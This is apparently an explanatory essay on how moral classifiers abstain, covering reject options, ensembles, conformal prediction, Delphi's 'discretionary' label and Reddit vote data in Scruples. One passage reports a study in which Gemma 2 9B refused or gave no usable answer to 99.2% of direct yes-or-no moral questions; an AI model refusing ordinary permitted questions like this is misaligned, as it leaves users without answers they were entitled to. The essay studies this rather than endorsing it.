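Rejecting 200 actions at random would have left the error rate at about 10%, so the confidence scores are informative, though far from ideal. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct verdict above every incorrect one. Such a system would have put all 100 errors among the 200 rejected actions, leaving none in the other 800. The paper traces such shortfalls to several causes, including confidence scores that rank items badly, networks too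 weak for the task, and labels that nobody could predict from the input.

The classifier also had a favoured label for each of the 200 rejected actions, and 140 of these labels (70%) were correct, compared with 95% on the actions it answered and the 50% expected from coin flips. Leaving these actions blank therefore withholds real information about how the crowd judged them. It is less clear that it also withholds a verdict, since a forecaster could be right 70% of the time without having made up their mind.

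Neither coverage nor selective risk can settle this, because neither depends on the labels the system would have given the inputs it rejects. If the developer replaced the 200 unreported labels with coin flips, coverage would still be 80% and selective risk still 5%. Franc and colleagues likewise say that predictions on rejected inputs "can be arbitrary".

An error rate also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. With the penalties used earlier, 200 abstentions add up to a penalty of 100. The 60 errors they prevent would have added up to only 60 if all were permissible acts that the classifier called wrong, and 300 if all were wrong acts that it called permissible. Abstaining lowers the total penalty only if more than ten of the 60 were wrong acts that the classifier called permissible.

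Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method that lets a user choose the selective risk in advance. Given a trained network, the method searches for a threshold that lets the network answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate on those answers below the chosen level with high probability. One test used a network that labelled 93.5% of small photographs correctly. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with a 99.9% chance of meeting that target, the system answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

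The promise holds only if new inputs come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. A developer could truthfully report a 1% error rate on ETHICS accounts, but that would not assure the same rate for users, who are more likely to ask about actions they find difficult. It also isn't clear what would count as an error when the action is contested. El-Yaniv and Wiener's best-known result has a similar limit. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarizes it as showing that a selective classifier can make no errors and still answer nearly everything, given enough examples and a finite set of possible rules to learn from. The result requires labels free of noise, which excludes labels that depend on which five people happened to vote.

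### What a blank means under different methods

The softmax probability is only one measure of confidence. A developer can rescale it, combine several networks, train the network to abstain, or replace the verdict with a set of labels, and the meaning of an abstention depends on the method.

Temperature scaling makes the least difference. With two labels, it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, so a developer who rejects the 200 lowest-ranked items in 1,000 will reject the same 200 at any temperature. Rabanser and Papernot found that methods of this type improve calibration but do little for selective prediction, because they rarely change the ranking.

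Scaling does matter if the losses assigned to errors and blanks fix the thresholds. An act that scores 0 for "wrong" and 3 for "permissible" has a probability of "wrong", p, of 0.05, so a system with thresholds at 0.1 and 0.5 outputs "permissible". Dividing the scores by 2 raises p to 0.18, and the system leaves a blank instead, because calling the act permissible looks too risky after this correction for overconfidence. Dividing the scores can't turn a "wrong" verdict into a blank, because a p above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

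An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting settings, whose probabilities the developer averages. Ten networks can average 0.5 because each gives 0.5, or because five give 0.95 and five give 0.05. Agreement on 0.5 suggests disputed labels, while a split suggests a lack of relevant data. The average favours neither verdict in both cases, but in a split each network strongly favours one. An ensemble can therefore have no hidden verdict even when every network in it has one.

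Combining networks can change which items get rejected, and Rabanser and Papernot found that it helps more than rescaling. Methods that imitate this with less computation are less reliable. Geifman and El-Yaniv ran a single network many times with random parts switched off and used the variation in its answers as a measure of uncertainty. On one large collection of photographs, at 60% coverage, this method had an error rate of more than 20%, compared with 10% for the plain softmax. Networks trained on the same filtered labels may also agree about an action that people dispute, as Singh and Pakrashi's image classifiers often did about photographs.

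Some systems abstain when an input doesn't resemble the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this novelty rejection, as opposed to ambiguity rejection, where the system abstains because a mistake is likely. If the system rejects a novel input before running the classifier, it never computes scores for "wrong" and "permissible", so no verdict is being withheld. The system is then more like a person who has never considered the question than one who has considered it and can't decide.

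#### Training a network to abstain

A developer can also train the classifier to abstain. Schuster (2024) describes a simple method in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of such systems. During training, the penalty is 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for an incorrect one, and a fixed amount such as 0.2 for an abstention, whatever the reference label. No training example is labelled "abstain", but the network learns to abstain on the kinds of input where its verdicts would often be incorrect.

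Schuster describes an experiment in which researchers smudged a tenth of their training images and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of new images confirmed that it was responding to the smudge. In a second version, the researchers randomized the labels of all the monkey pictures, and the network learned to abstain when it detected monkey features. A moral classifier trained this way on unfiltered votes might similarly abstain at any mention of abortion, whatever the person in the story did. If it were trained on ETHICS, it would have few disputed labels to learn from, so it would mostly abstain on accounts that are hard for the network rather than accounts that people disagree about.

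Schuster argues that learned abstention is closer to suspended judgment than abstention by threshold is. A system with a threshold first selects an answer to "Was this wrong?" and then checks whether that answer is certain enough. If it returns a blank, it does so only because of low certainty, and it has already decided whether the act was wrong. A network that has learned to abstain chooses between abstaining and giving a verdict in response to the original question. Schuster makes an exception for networks trained on examples that people have labelled "abstain", because abstention is then just one more answer for the network to reproduce.

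This distinction seems to depend too much on how the programmer writes the code. One program can follow Chow's rule by comparing the expected losses 5p, 1 − p and 0.5 and printing the output with the lowest, without first selecting a verdict. Another can pick the verdict with the lower expected loss and then check whether abstaining would lower it further. The two programs give identical outputs, so it would be strange if one suspended judgment and the other didn't.

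*SelectiveNet* (2019) trains prediction and abstention together but describes them as separate functions, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to accept the prediction. This raises a further doubt about Schuster's argument, which counts SelectiveNet among the systems that merge the two. The predicting function labels even the inputs that the system rejects, so a developer can recover a hidden verdict from it as easily as from a classifier with a threshold. Schuster is more convincing in saying that a trained network has learned from the data when to abstain, whereas a threshold is a rule that the programmer imposed.

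That advantage may not make the abstentions any better. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), language models trained to abstain appear to do better largely because they have become better at answering, rather than at choosing when to abstain.

#### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single verdict with a set of labels. The developer chooses an error rate, say 10%, and runs the classifier on labelled accounts from outside its training data. Each account gets a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its reference label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 accounts and a 10% error rate, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. For a new action, the set contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

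The set will then contain the reference label at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) explains that this requires only that the new actions and the labelled accounts be exchangeable, roughly meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. (Researchers also call this guarantee "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of inputs that get a verdict.) The guarantee doesn't extend to contested actions, because they are not exchangeable with accounts that have passed the ETHICS filters.

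If the cutoff is 0.6, a label needs a probability of at least 0.4 to enter the set. At 0.80, the set for the birthday dinner contains only "wrong", and at 0.52 it contains both labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a set of several labels as uncertainty, a single label as confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to belong to any class.

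With two labels and the score used here, an empty set from a moral classifier is not a sign that the case is unusual. If the cutoff is 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7, so the ordinary dinner at 0.52 gets an empty set. Cutoffs below 0.5 can produce an empty set but never both labels, and cutoffs above 0.5 do the reverse. If the classifier is right about 90% of the accounts, a target error rate of 5% puts the cutoff above 0.5 and a target of 20% puts it below. The same action with the same probabilities can therefore get both labels or neither, depending on the error rate the developer chose.

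A set with both labels means that the method can't exclude either verdict at the chosen error rate, not that the action is both wrong and permissible. Of all these outputs, it looks the most like withheld judgment because it leaves both answers open without ranking them, as Jon does when he says "perhaps" to both questions about stealing. But the probabilities used to build the set still rank them, at 0.52 to 0.48.

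#### The lack of tests on moral labels

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies a reject option, an ensemble or conformal sets to moral labels, so their effects there must mostly be inferred from how they behave on photographs and ordinary text. The closest studies count language models' non-answers, which have causes other than a reject option. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often eight models refused to answer moral probes or gave an unusable reply. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, failed to answer 99.2% of one set of yes-or-no questions in their direct form, but only 3.4% when the researchers recast the cues as easy puzzles. Five of the eight models answered nearly everything in every form.

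No confidence threshold triggered Gemma's refusals. They were probably a reaction to the wording, since turning the cues into a puzzle is unlikely to have raised Gemma's confidence in the answers much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closer to a real reject option by letting language models flip a coin between two patients, but the models still select the coin flip themselves instead of having a rule impose it.

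### The default after a blank

When a classifier abstains, whoever or whatever relies on it still has to act or not act. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used models with commonsense moral knowledge as an "artificial conscience" to steer software agents through 25 text-based adventure games. Suppose such a conscience had a reject option and abstained when the agent was about to take a lantern from a stranger's house. Abstaining would have the same effect as "permissible" if the agent's default were to go ahead, and the same effect as "wrong" if its default were to choose a different move.

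An agent that asks a person what to do still doesn't take the lantern while it waits. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as a "wrong" verdict until someone replies, and permanently if the opportunity passes first. Waiting can still be the best default when a mistake would be irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action as abstention, and notes that an agent can't repair an irreversible action with a verbal correction afterwards.

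The loss from abstaining also depends on the default. The calculation with 5, 1 and 0.5 gave every abstention the same loss, whether the act was wrong or permissible. But if the agent goes ahead after an abstention, the expected loss is 5p, the same as for "permissible". If the agent refrains, the expected loss is 1 − p, the same as for "wrong". Under either default, abstaining never has a lower expected loss than the better verdict, so Chow's rule gives no reason to abstain.

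A fixed cost of 0.5 makes sense if the system passes the question to a person who always answers correctly and whose time costs 0.5. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies policies like this, which use two thresholds to select a middle band of cases for human review. But real reviewers make mistakes, and if they are wrong 10% of the time about both kinds of act, asking costs 0.5 for their time plus 0.1 × (1 + 4p) for their errors. Asking then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.29, instead of between 0.1 and 0.5. For an act with a p of 0.4, the system should therefore print "wrong" without asking a reviewer.

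Refraining whenever the classifier abstains is not always possible. A hospital system might abstain both on giving a patient a risky drug and on not giving it. Refraining would then rule out both options, but one of them must happen. Going ahead by default avoids this problem, since both options can be permissible, but it permits whatever the system couldn't classify.

If the output goes to a person instead of an agent, that person decides what to do when the classifier abstains. How people do this is largely unknown. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that research has focused on when a system should abstain and paid little attention to how users react. Better advice doesn't help users if a few abstentions make them less willing to accept it.

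A default gives a blank the practical effect of a verdict, but it does not show that the system favoured that verdict. Someone who can't decide whether eating meat is wrong still either eats it or doesn't, while remaining undecided. The default can even conflict with the label the classifier considers more probable. With the costs used earlier, an act with a p of 0.12 gets a blank, so an agent that refrains by default will not perform it, even though the classifier gave "permissible" a probability of 88%.

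## Delphi's third label, "discretionary"

A developer who doesn't want to sort every action into "wrong" or "permissible" can also add a third label and train the classifier on examples of it. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, labels actions positive, discretionary or negative. Jiang and colleagues, whose journal article on Delphi appeared in 2025, define the middle label as a neutral class for decisions that are "up to individual discretion". It means that doing the action and not doing it are both permissible, though users could easily mistake it for a refusal to judge. Someone who tells a friend that it's up to her whether to skip a birthday dinner implies that she would do nothing wrong either way. A person who has thought about the dinner and can't decide whether skipping it is wrong couldn't honestly tell her this.

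### The data behind the label

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had earlier trained this model on six sets of questions about everyday common sense and named the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgments. They chose UNICORN because they reasoned that moral judgments often require knowledge of how the world works, for example when someone asks whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin. However, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that a version trained directly from T5-11B, without the common-sense questions, was just as accurate with the three labels.

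Delphi has two main input modes. In free-form mode, a user enters an action or a question, such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?", and Delphi returns one of the three labels and a short phrase such as "it's rude". In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees and adds a phrase ("no, women can"). Only the free-form mode has a discretionary label. Its examples come from four older datasets, which *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists with their sizes:

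| Source | Free-form examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 971,620 | Positive, discretionary, negative |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Good, bad |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Good, bad |
| ETHICS (short accounts only) | 20,948 | Good, bad |

Every discretionary label therefore comes from Social Chemistry. Its crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. A rule of thumb combines a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". In the Norm Bank, the action is the input and the judgment is the phrase that Delphi should return. The three-way label comes from a further annotation of the rule. Because every rule of thumb contains a judgment, a worker who couldn't judge an action would have been unable to write a rule about it.

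The other three sources have no middle label, and some of their examples have more favourable labels in the Norm Bank than they had originally. ETHICS labelled actions either "clearly wrong" or "not clearly wrong", but in the Norm Bank "I used the food with permission" gets the answer "It's good". A social media post gets the good label if it is neither offensive nor lewd. Many "positive" actions are therefore merely unobjectionable, as are many discretionary ones, so Delphi had to learn a distinction that its training data draw inconsistently.

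### Merging permission with approval

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* acknowledges that the boundary is unclear. Delphi labels "eating apples" discretionary, for instance, although the paper considers it a good thing to do. For this reason *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports accuracy both with all three labels and with positive and discretionary merged into one:

| System | Three labels | Two labels after merging |
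|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| Always giving the most common label | 40.6% | 66.1% |

Merging "positive" and "discretionary" into one label cuts Delphi's error rate from 19.6% to 6.5%. The 13.1 points removed, two-thirds of its errors, are all cases in which Delphi gave one of these labels when the other was correct.

The bottom row also implies that either 25.5% or 40.6% of the items are discretionary. Positive and discretionary items together make up 66.1% of the total, which leaves 33.9% for negative items. The most common label covers 40.6%, so it must be either positive or discretionary, and the other covers the remaining 25.5%. Delphi mixes up these two labels on about one in five of the items that carry either of them. If it always chose the more common one, it would be wrong on 39% of them, so it did learn something about the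 difference.

Merging "discretionary" with "good" is reasonable if the only question is whether Delphi calls acceptable things wrong. For example, Delphi doesn't condemn eating apples by labelling it discretionary when the crowd labelled it good. But the merger also counts a classifier as correct when it mistakes permission for approval. The automatic scoring of Delphi's phrases is even looser, because it sorts about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative and counts "it's good" and "you should" as a match. If "it's okay" is also on the positive list, as seems likely, Delphi can tell people that they should do something the crowd merely allowed and still be scored as correct.

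The often-quoted accuracy of 92.8% depends even less on the third label. Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, but the tables in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* suggest it is an average of two human ratings. Three new crowdworkers voted on whether each phrase in a sample of Delphi's output was plausible. They accepted 91.2% of the free-form phrases and 94.3% of the yes/no phrases, which average 92.75%.

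Half of that average comes from a mode that has no discretionary label. In the other half, a rater could find both "it's okay" and "it's good" plausible for eating apples, so confusing permission with approval would often not lower Delphi's score. Plausibility is also an easy test to pass when people disagree, since a rater who thinks skipping the birthday dinner is fine might still accept "it's rude" as plausible. Delphi picks the wrong label out of three for about one action in five, which a reader would not guess from the 92.8% figure alone.

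Another calculation leaves out the discretionary label. To steer a program that writes stories, the team had Delphi score each possible next sentence as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". A story scores 0 if Delphi gives it "discretionary" with certainty, but also if Delphi gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 0.5 each. The story-writing program therefore gets the same score for a confident permission as for complete uncertainty about whether the story is good or bad.

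### Half a point for "discretionary"

Outside researchers have also had to decide how to score a discretionary answer. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with psychologists' morality questionnaires to find out which principles its answers fit. They rewrote each item as several prompts and worked out how a firm believer in the relevant principle would respond. Delphi got one point for the same answer, zero for the opposite answer, and half a point for "discretionary".

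Fraser and colleagues took a nine-statement questionnaire that measures agreement with utilitarianism and turned each statement into two prompts, one about doing what a utilitarian would recommend and one about not doing it. The last column below shows what Delphi would have scored if "discretionary" had counted as permission.

| Prompt | A utilitarian's answer | Delphi's label | Score | Score if "discretionary" is a permission |
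|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing your own leg to save a life | Good | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Not sacrificing your leg to save a life | Bad | Discretionary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds | Good | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Not torturing that person | Bad | Discretionary | 0.5 | 0 |

A utilitarian thinks it wrong to keep your leg and let someone die. If Delphi's label means that the choice is up to you, it contradicts the utilitarian's view and should score zero. Half a point would suit an undecided answer. On other prompts, half a point may be too little. Fraser and colleagues also entered "An action that is a religious tradition", for which the expected answer was "right". If "right" only means "not wrong", a label that permits the action matches it completely.

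Most of the prompts about not acting got half a point, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi is less definite about inaction than about action. But under the published definition of "discretionary", these answers are definite. They do give reason to doubt that Delphi uses the label as defined, because the two answers about torture contradict each other. Delphi labels torturing the prisoner wrong, but it labels not torturing him discretionary, which implies that torturing him is allowed.

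Delphi's label for not torturing came with the phrase "It's expected", which fits a requirement better than a free choice. Delphi generates the label and phrase together as one piece of text, and the published descriptions mention no check that they agree. The phrase also doesn't settle what the label means, because Delphi returns "It's expected" for mowing the lawn too. The answers about the leg do make sense together, since many people think that giving up a leg to save a stranger would be admirable but not required.

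If any actions are discretionary, harmless breaches of convention should be. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 short descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour from an earlier psychological study, including a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. The study's 330 participants had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 negative, including the ketchup example, and none discretionary, so the other five must have been positive.

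Delphi didn't use the label for hard cases either. It labelled pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers to one as acceptable, and pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar as wrong. It also labelled the sacrifice as wrong in all eight other stories about sacrificing one person for others. It gave the same verdict on five "harmless but disgusting" acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Including the 16 breaches of convention, Delphi labelled none of the 31 stories discretionary. It is easy to find people who can't decide about the streetcar, but Delphi's output gave no indication of this.

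Abortion is an even clearer case, because many people believe the choice is up to the individual. According to early press reports, Delphi answered "It's murder" to "aborting a baby", with a negative label. A later version answered "It's acceptable", with a positive label. The two answers take opposite sides of a public dispute, and neither was labelled "discretionary". Fraser and colleagues point out that the new answer leaves out a sizeable minority of Americans. "Discretionary" would also have left them out, since someone who thinks abortion is wrong doesn't think it is up to the individual.

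### Neutral votes in the hybrid version

Delphi can make serious mistakes, such as labelling genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. To catch such errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that checks Delphi's answers against one another and against explicit rules.

The worked example is "shooting a bear to save your child". The hybrid first paraphrases the sentence, for instance "defending your child by shooting a bear", and splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi labels each version and each part. A separate program infers likely background facts, such as that the person wants to protect someone, and a set of rules produces further labels from these facts. The rules come from ten principles, including "do not kill", that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as a summary of ordinary morality.

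Each label becomes a node in a graph, with a value of 1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for neutral, which Jiang and colleagues equate with "morally discretionary". A line joins two nodes if their labels conflict logically. The hybrid then decides which nodes to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

total weight of the nodes kept + number of conflicts in which at least one node is dropped

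Delphi's labels for the whole sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its labels for the parts and the labels from the rules each have a weight of 1. The team chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

Suppose Delphi's label for the whole sentence conflicts with k rules that don't conflict with one another. Keeping every node gives 3 for Delphi's label and k for the rules, or 3 + k. Dropping Delphi's label gives k for the rules and another k for the conflicts this resolves, or 2k. Dropping the label is better only if 2k is greater than 3 + k, so it takes at least four rules to overrule Delphi on the whole sentence.

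The final label is then the most common label among the remaining nodes. Neutral nodes count in the same way as negative ones, so three neutral nodes and two negative nodes give "neutral". This makes sense if neutral means that the action is permissible, as it does in one of the rules. That rule returns neutral when a sentence suggests protecting life more strongly than killing, on the grounds that the killing may be justified.

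Other neutral nodes are harder to interpret. In the bear example, four of the five labels from the rules are neutral, including those for obeying the law and causing pain. The label for obeying the law may be neutral only because the sentence describes nothing illegal. If so, a rule that had no bearing on the case counted toward "it's up to you". The graph has no separate value for irrelevant rules, so unless the hybrid leaves them out, enough of them could outweigh a rule that identifies something wrong.

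The final label for shooting the bear is neutral, even though Delphi labels one wording of the sentence negative. The neutral label seems fair if the question is whether the shooting was wrong. It is more doubtful as a claim that the choice was up to the parent, since many people would blame a parent who had a gun and let the bear attack.

On a set of morally charged questions from Delphi's public demo, the hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi, but on the Norm Bank it was 2.0 points less accurate. Both comparisons merge neutral with positive, so they don't measure how well the hybrid uses the neutral label. Five people judged each charged question. The team put the questions the judges disagreed on into a separate "ambiguous" group but still counted the majority answer as correct, so a model got no credit for leaving those questions open.

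### Situations that call for no moral judgment

Talat and colleagues make a more basic objection to Delphi. They describe it as a model of p(j | s), the probability of a judgment j given a situation s. The training data consist of pairs of a situation and a judgment, and training presumably adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)

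Delphi's probabilities for all possible judgments add up to one for every situation, including situations that nobody would judge morally, so it always has a judgment to return. Talat and colleagues argue that the model would be good only if its training situations were representative of those that require or allow a moral judgment, and they don't see how anyone could establish that.

They give examples of situations that don't qualify. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "It's bad". Drinking it may be unpleasant or unhealthy, but it isn't unethical. Delphi answers "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" with "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule. Even "should I do my homework?" can be about what the person wants, what would serve their goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could be a moral question. Delphi answers without establishing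 which one the user meant.

The label "discretionary" could apply to situations like these, since *Can Machines Learn Morality?* says that many discretionary situations have no strong moral implications. But then the same label covers both choices that people have judged permissible and matters that they wouldn't think of judging. It also didn't prevent the answer about soy milk, which a user could easily read as a moral criticism.

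The Delphi team has replied to other criticisms from Talat and colleagues. Talat and colleagues argue that predicting moral judgments amounts to issuing them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* answers that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues also argue that a system trained on conflicting opinions can't be a coherent moral guide. The paper answers that a moral theory has to be consistent once finished but can start from conflicting intuitions, which philosophers routinely revise until they fit together.

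Neither reply addresses the soy milk example. The later article comes closest, where Jiang and colleagues cite psychologists who find no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions, and therefore include both in the Norm Bank. This is a reasonable defence of labelling bad manners, and perhaps of judging the ketchup example too. It doesn't help with allergies, since a person who drinks soy milk despite an allergy breaks no convention either. The comparison with surveys is also less favourable to Delphi than it seems, because surveys commonly let people answer "don't know" and report how many did, and the Norm Bank has no equivalent.

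### What a fourth label would need

To add a "no judgment" label for people who withhold judgment on an action, Delphi's developers would have to ask people again and let them answer that they can't decide. Relabelling the Norm Bank wouldn't work, because it takes its judgments unchanged from its sources. Rules of thumb contain a judgment by design. Moral Stories required its writers to produce one moral and one immoral action for each story, and ETHICS excluded the accounts on which people disagreed.

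For an improved version called Delphi+, the team showed annotators Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from users of the public demo and asked them to correct any that were incorrect. Someone with no view on an action has little reason to change "it's rude", so this procedure would record many undecided people as agreeing with Delphi. To avoid that, annotators would have to see the question without the answer.

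They would also need several ways to decline. A person might give no verdict on the soy milk because it isn't a moral question. The same person might want to know who is calling before judging "ignoring a phone call". (Delphi labels it rude to ignore a friend's call, but not if the two have just had a fight.) In other cases, the person might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to decide. If one label covered all three situations, users would not know whether to rephrase the question, supply more facts or accept that the matter is open.

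The yes/no examples would need new pairs of statements as well as an extra option. The team made the existing pairs by taking rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and using an automatic procedure to reverse the judgment to "it is rude". Delphi then learned to agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. This works only for people who have a view. Someone who has withheld judgment about skipping the dinner would accept neither "it's wrong to skip it" nor "it's okay to skip it", so both statements would need the answer "undecided". The procedure can't generate such pairs from rules that already contain a judgment.

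Majority votes would then remove many of the new labels. Suppose that each of three annotators has a 20% chance of answering "no judgment" on some action, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of them do so is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so an answer that a fifth of people give would become the official label only about a tenth of the time. If 5% of people gave it, it would win less than 1% of the time. The Delphi+ data suggest a better method. The team kept differing answers to the same question as separate training examples, which would let a network learn that a fifth of people withhold judgment. It would also keep apart two results that a majority vote can blur, a crowd in which everyone is undecided and a crowd in which half say "wrong" and half say "okay".

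The number of examples might not be the main obstacle. Jiang and colleagues report that training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9% accuracy on the fairly easy task of separating good from bad. But even with the full training set, Delphi confuses positive with discretionary on one in five of the relevant items. The difference between "it's up to you" and "I can't decide" may be just as hard to learn from a short description of an action.

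The scoring would also have to change. It currently sorts phrases into positive and negative, and "I can't decide" is neither. The new label wouldn't fit on the scale from −1 to 1 either, because 0 already means that an action is permitted. If the developers merged the label with "positive", as they do with "discretionary", Delphi would get full marks for telling undecided people that an action is fine.

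Even with these changes, "no judgment" would still be a forecast of what people say. For the birthday dinner, the network might give it a probability of 0.40, with 0.35 for "negative" and 0.25 for "discretionary". It would print "no judgment" as the most likely single answer, while also predicting that 60% of people have a view. If it gave "no judgment" a probability of 0.95, it would be very confident that people are undecided, much as a pollster can be sure that most voters haven't made up their minds. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* leaves to future work the separate task of teaching machines to express their own uncertainty or to give a confidence score to each of several conflicting judgments. A fourth label wouldn't accomplish that, because a network can be uncertain about which of the four labels to print.

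## Reddit verdicts in Scruples and a divided crowd

A moral classifier can predict how people's votes would be distributed instead of giving only the most likely label. Training one to do this requires data that keep the individual votes. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected such data for *Scruples* from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. The longer ETHICS accounts come from the same forum but include only posts on which nearly all voters agreed, whereas *Scruples* also includes posts that divided them.

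The larger part of Scruples, the Anecdotes, consists of 32,766 posts and 626,714 votes on them. Commenters vote by putting an abbreviation in their reply, and Lourie and colleagues converted each abbreviation into one of five labels. The shares below come from a subset of 2,500 posts.

| Label | Meaning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| AUTHOR | The author of the post is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| OTHER | The other party is in the wrong | 54.4% |
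| EVERYBODY | Everyone is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| NOBODY | Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| INFO | The voter needs more information | 2.1% |

In one post, the author describes saying "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and closing the door. All seven voters chose OTHER. The median post has eight votes, though a few have thousands.

The smaller part, the Dilemmas, contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the post titles. In one pair, the actions are telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Crowdworkers picked the less ethical action in each pair, and all five who judged this pair picked the first. The labels don't allow for a tie, so a worker who saw no difference between two actions still counts as having a preference.

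### INFO as an abstention

Four of the five labels are verdicts, including NOBODY, which clears everyone involved. INFO is the only abstention, and it is a person's choice rather than the result of a threshold. Someone who reads about the skipped birthday dinner might reply, "INFO: did you tell your friend in advance?" This voter has considered the case without taking a side and has named the fact that might decide it. When a classifier with a reject option abstains, the user doesn't learn what information is missing.

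The forum has no label for readers who have all the relevant facts and still can't decide. INFO is for posts that lack relevant facts, so these readers probably move on without voting. The vote shares therefore leave out an unknown number of them.

An INFO voter can also lean towards a verdict, but the rules for extracting votes assign only one label to each comment. If a commenter asks for a fact and adds that the author is probably in the right, the comment counts as either a request or a verdict. Lourie and colleagues checked these rules by hand and found that they missed 22% of INFO votes, a higher share than for any other label.

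*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that asks questions much like those INFO voters ask. Given a situation such as "lie to my friend", it tries to find the question whose answer would matter most to the moral judgment. But each situation already has a default judgment of bad, okay or good, which the answer may strengthen or weaken. A person who asks for more information may not have a default judgment.

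Language models rarely choose INFO when a prompt offers it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models recent posts from the forum. When the prompt told the models to choose one of the five labels, they gave no verdict in 0.2% or 2.0% of replies, depending on the prompt's layout. When the models saw only the post, the figure was 21.0%, although this includes replies that gave advice without asking for any facts. Two people who sorted 100 of these free-form replies into the five categories agreed on only 66.1% of them, and they often disagreed about whether a reply meant NOBODY, which is a permission, or INFO, which is an abstention.

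Researchers often reduce the votes to whether the author was wrong. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) counts EVERYBODY as blaming the author and NOBODY as clearing the author, and excludes posts labelled INFO. The first two steps lose what voters thought of the other party but get the author's part right. INFO votes don't belong on either side, so researchers who want two labels have to drop them. Suppose that two versions of the dinner story each get 100 votes:

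| | AUTHOR | OTHER | EVERYBODY | NOBODY | INFO | Share blaming the author, without INFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Second version | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 50% |

After the reduction, the readers of both versions look evenly divided. But most readers of the second version haven't reached a verdict, and many of them might if its author added a sentence to the post.

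Because only 2.1% of votes are INFO, dropping them changes few totals. If they were spread evenly, only about one in six posts with eight votes would have any. They more likely cluster on posts that leave out something important, where an abstention is most informative.

### Predicting the votes

Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict the share of votes for each label and scored them by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

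cross-entropy = −(share₁ × ln p₁ + share₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first label, and share₁ is the share of voters who chose it. Suppose that 60% of voters call skipping the dinner wrong and 40% call it acceptable. A forecast of 60/40 scores 0.67, a forecast of 50/50 scores 0.69, and a forecast of 90/10 scores 0.98. The 90/10 forecast favours the majority's verdict but scores worse than an even guess because it gives the minority too little weight.

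Even a perfect forecast of a divided vote has a score well above zero, so a raw score doesn't show how much a model could improve. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an imaginary oracle that knows what share of the whole community would choose each label, but not how the actual voters chose. Their method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to different sets of shares and is called a Beta distribution when there are two labels.

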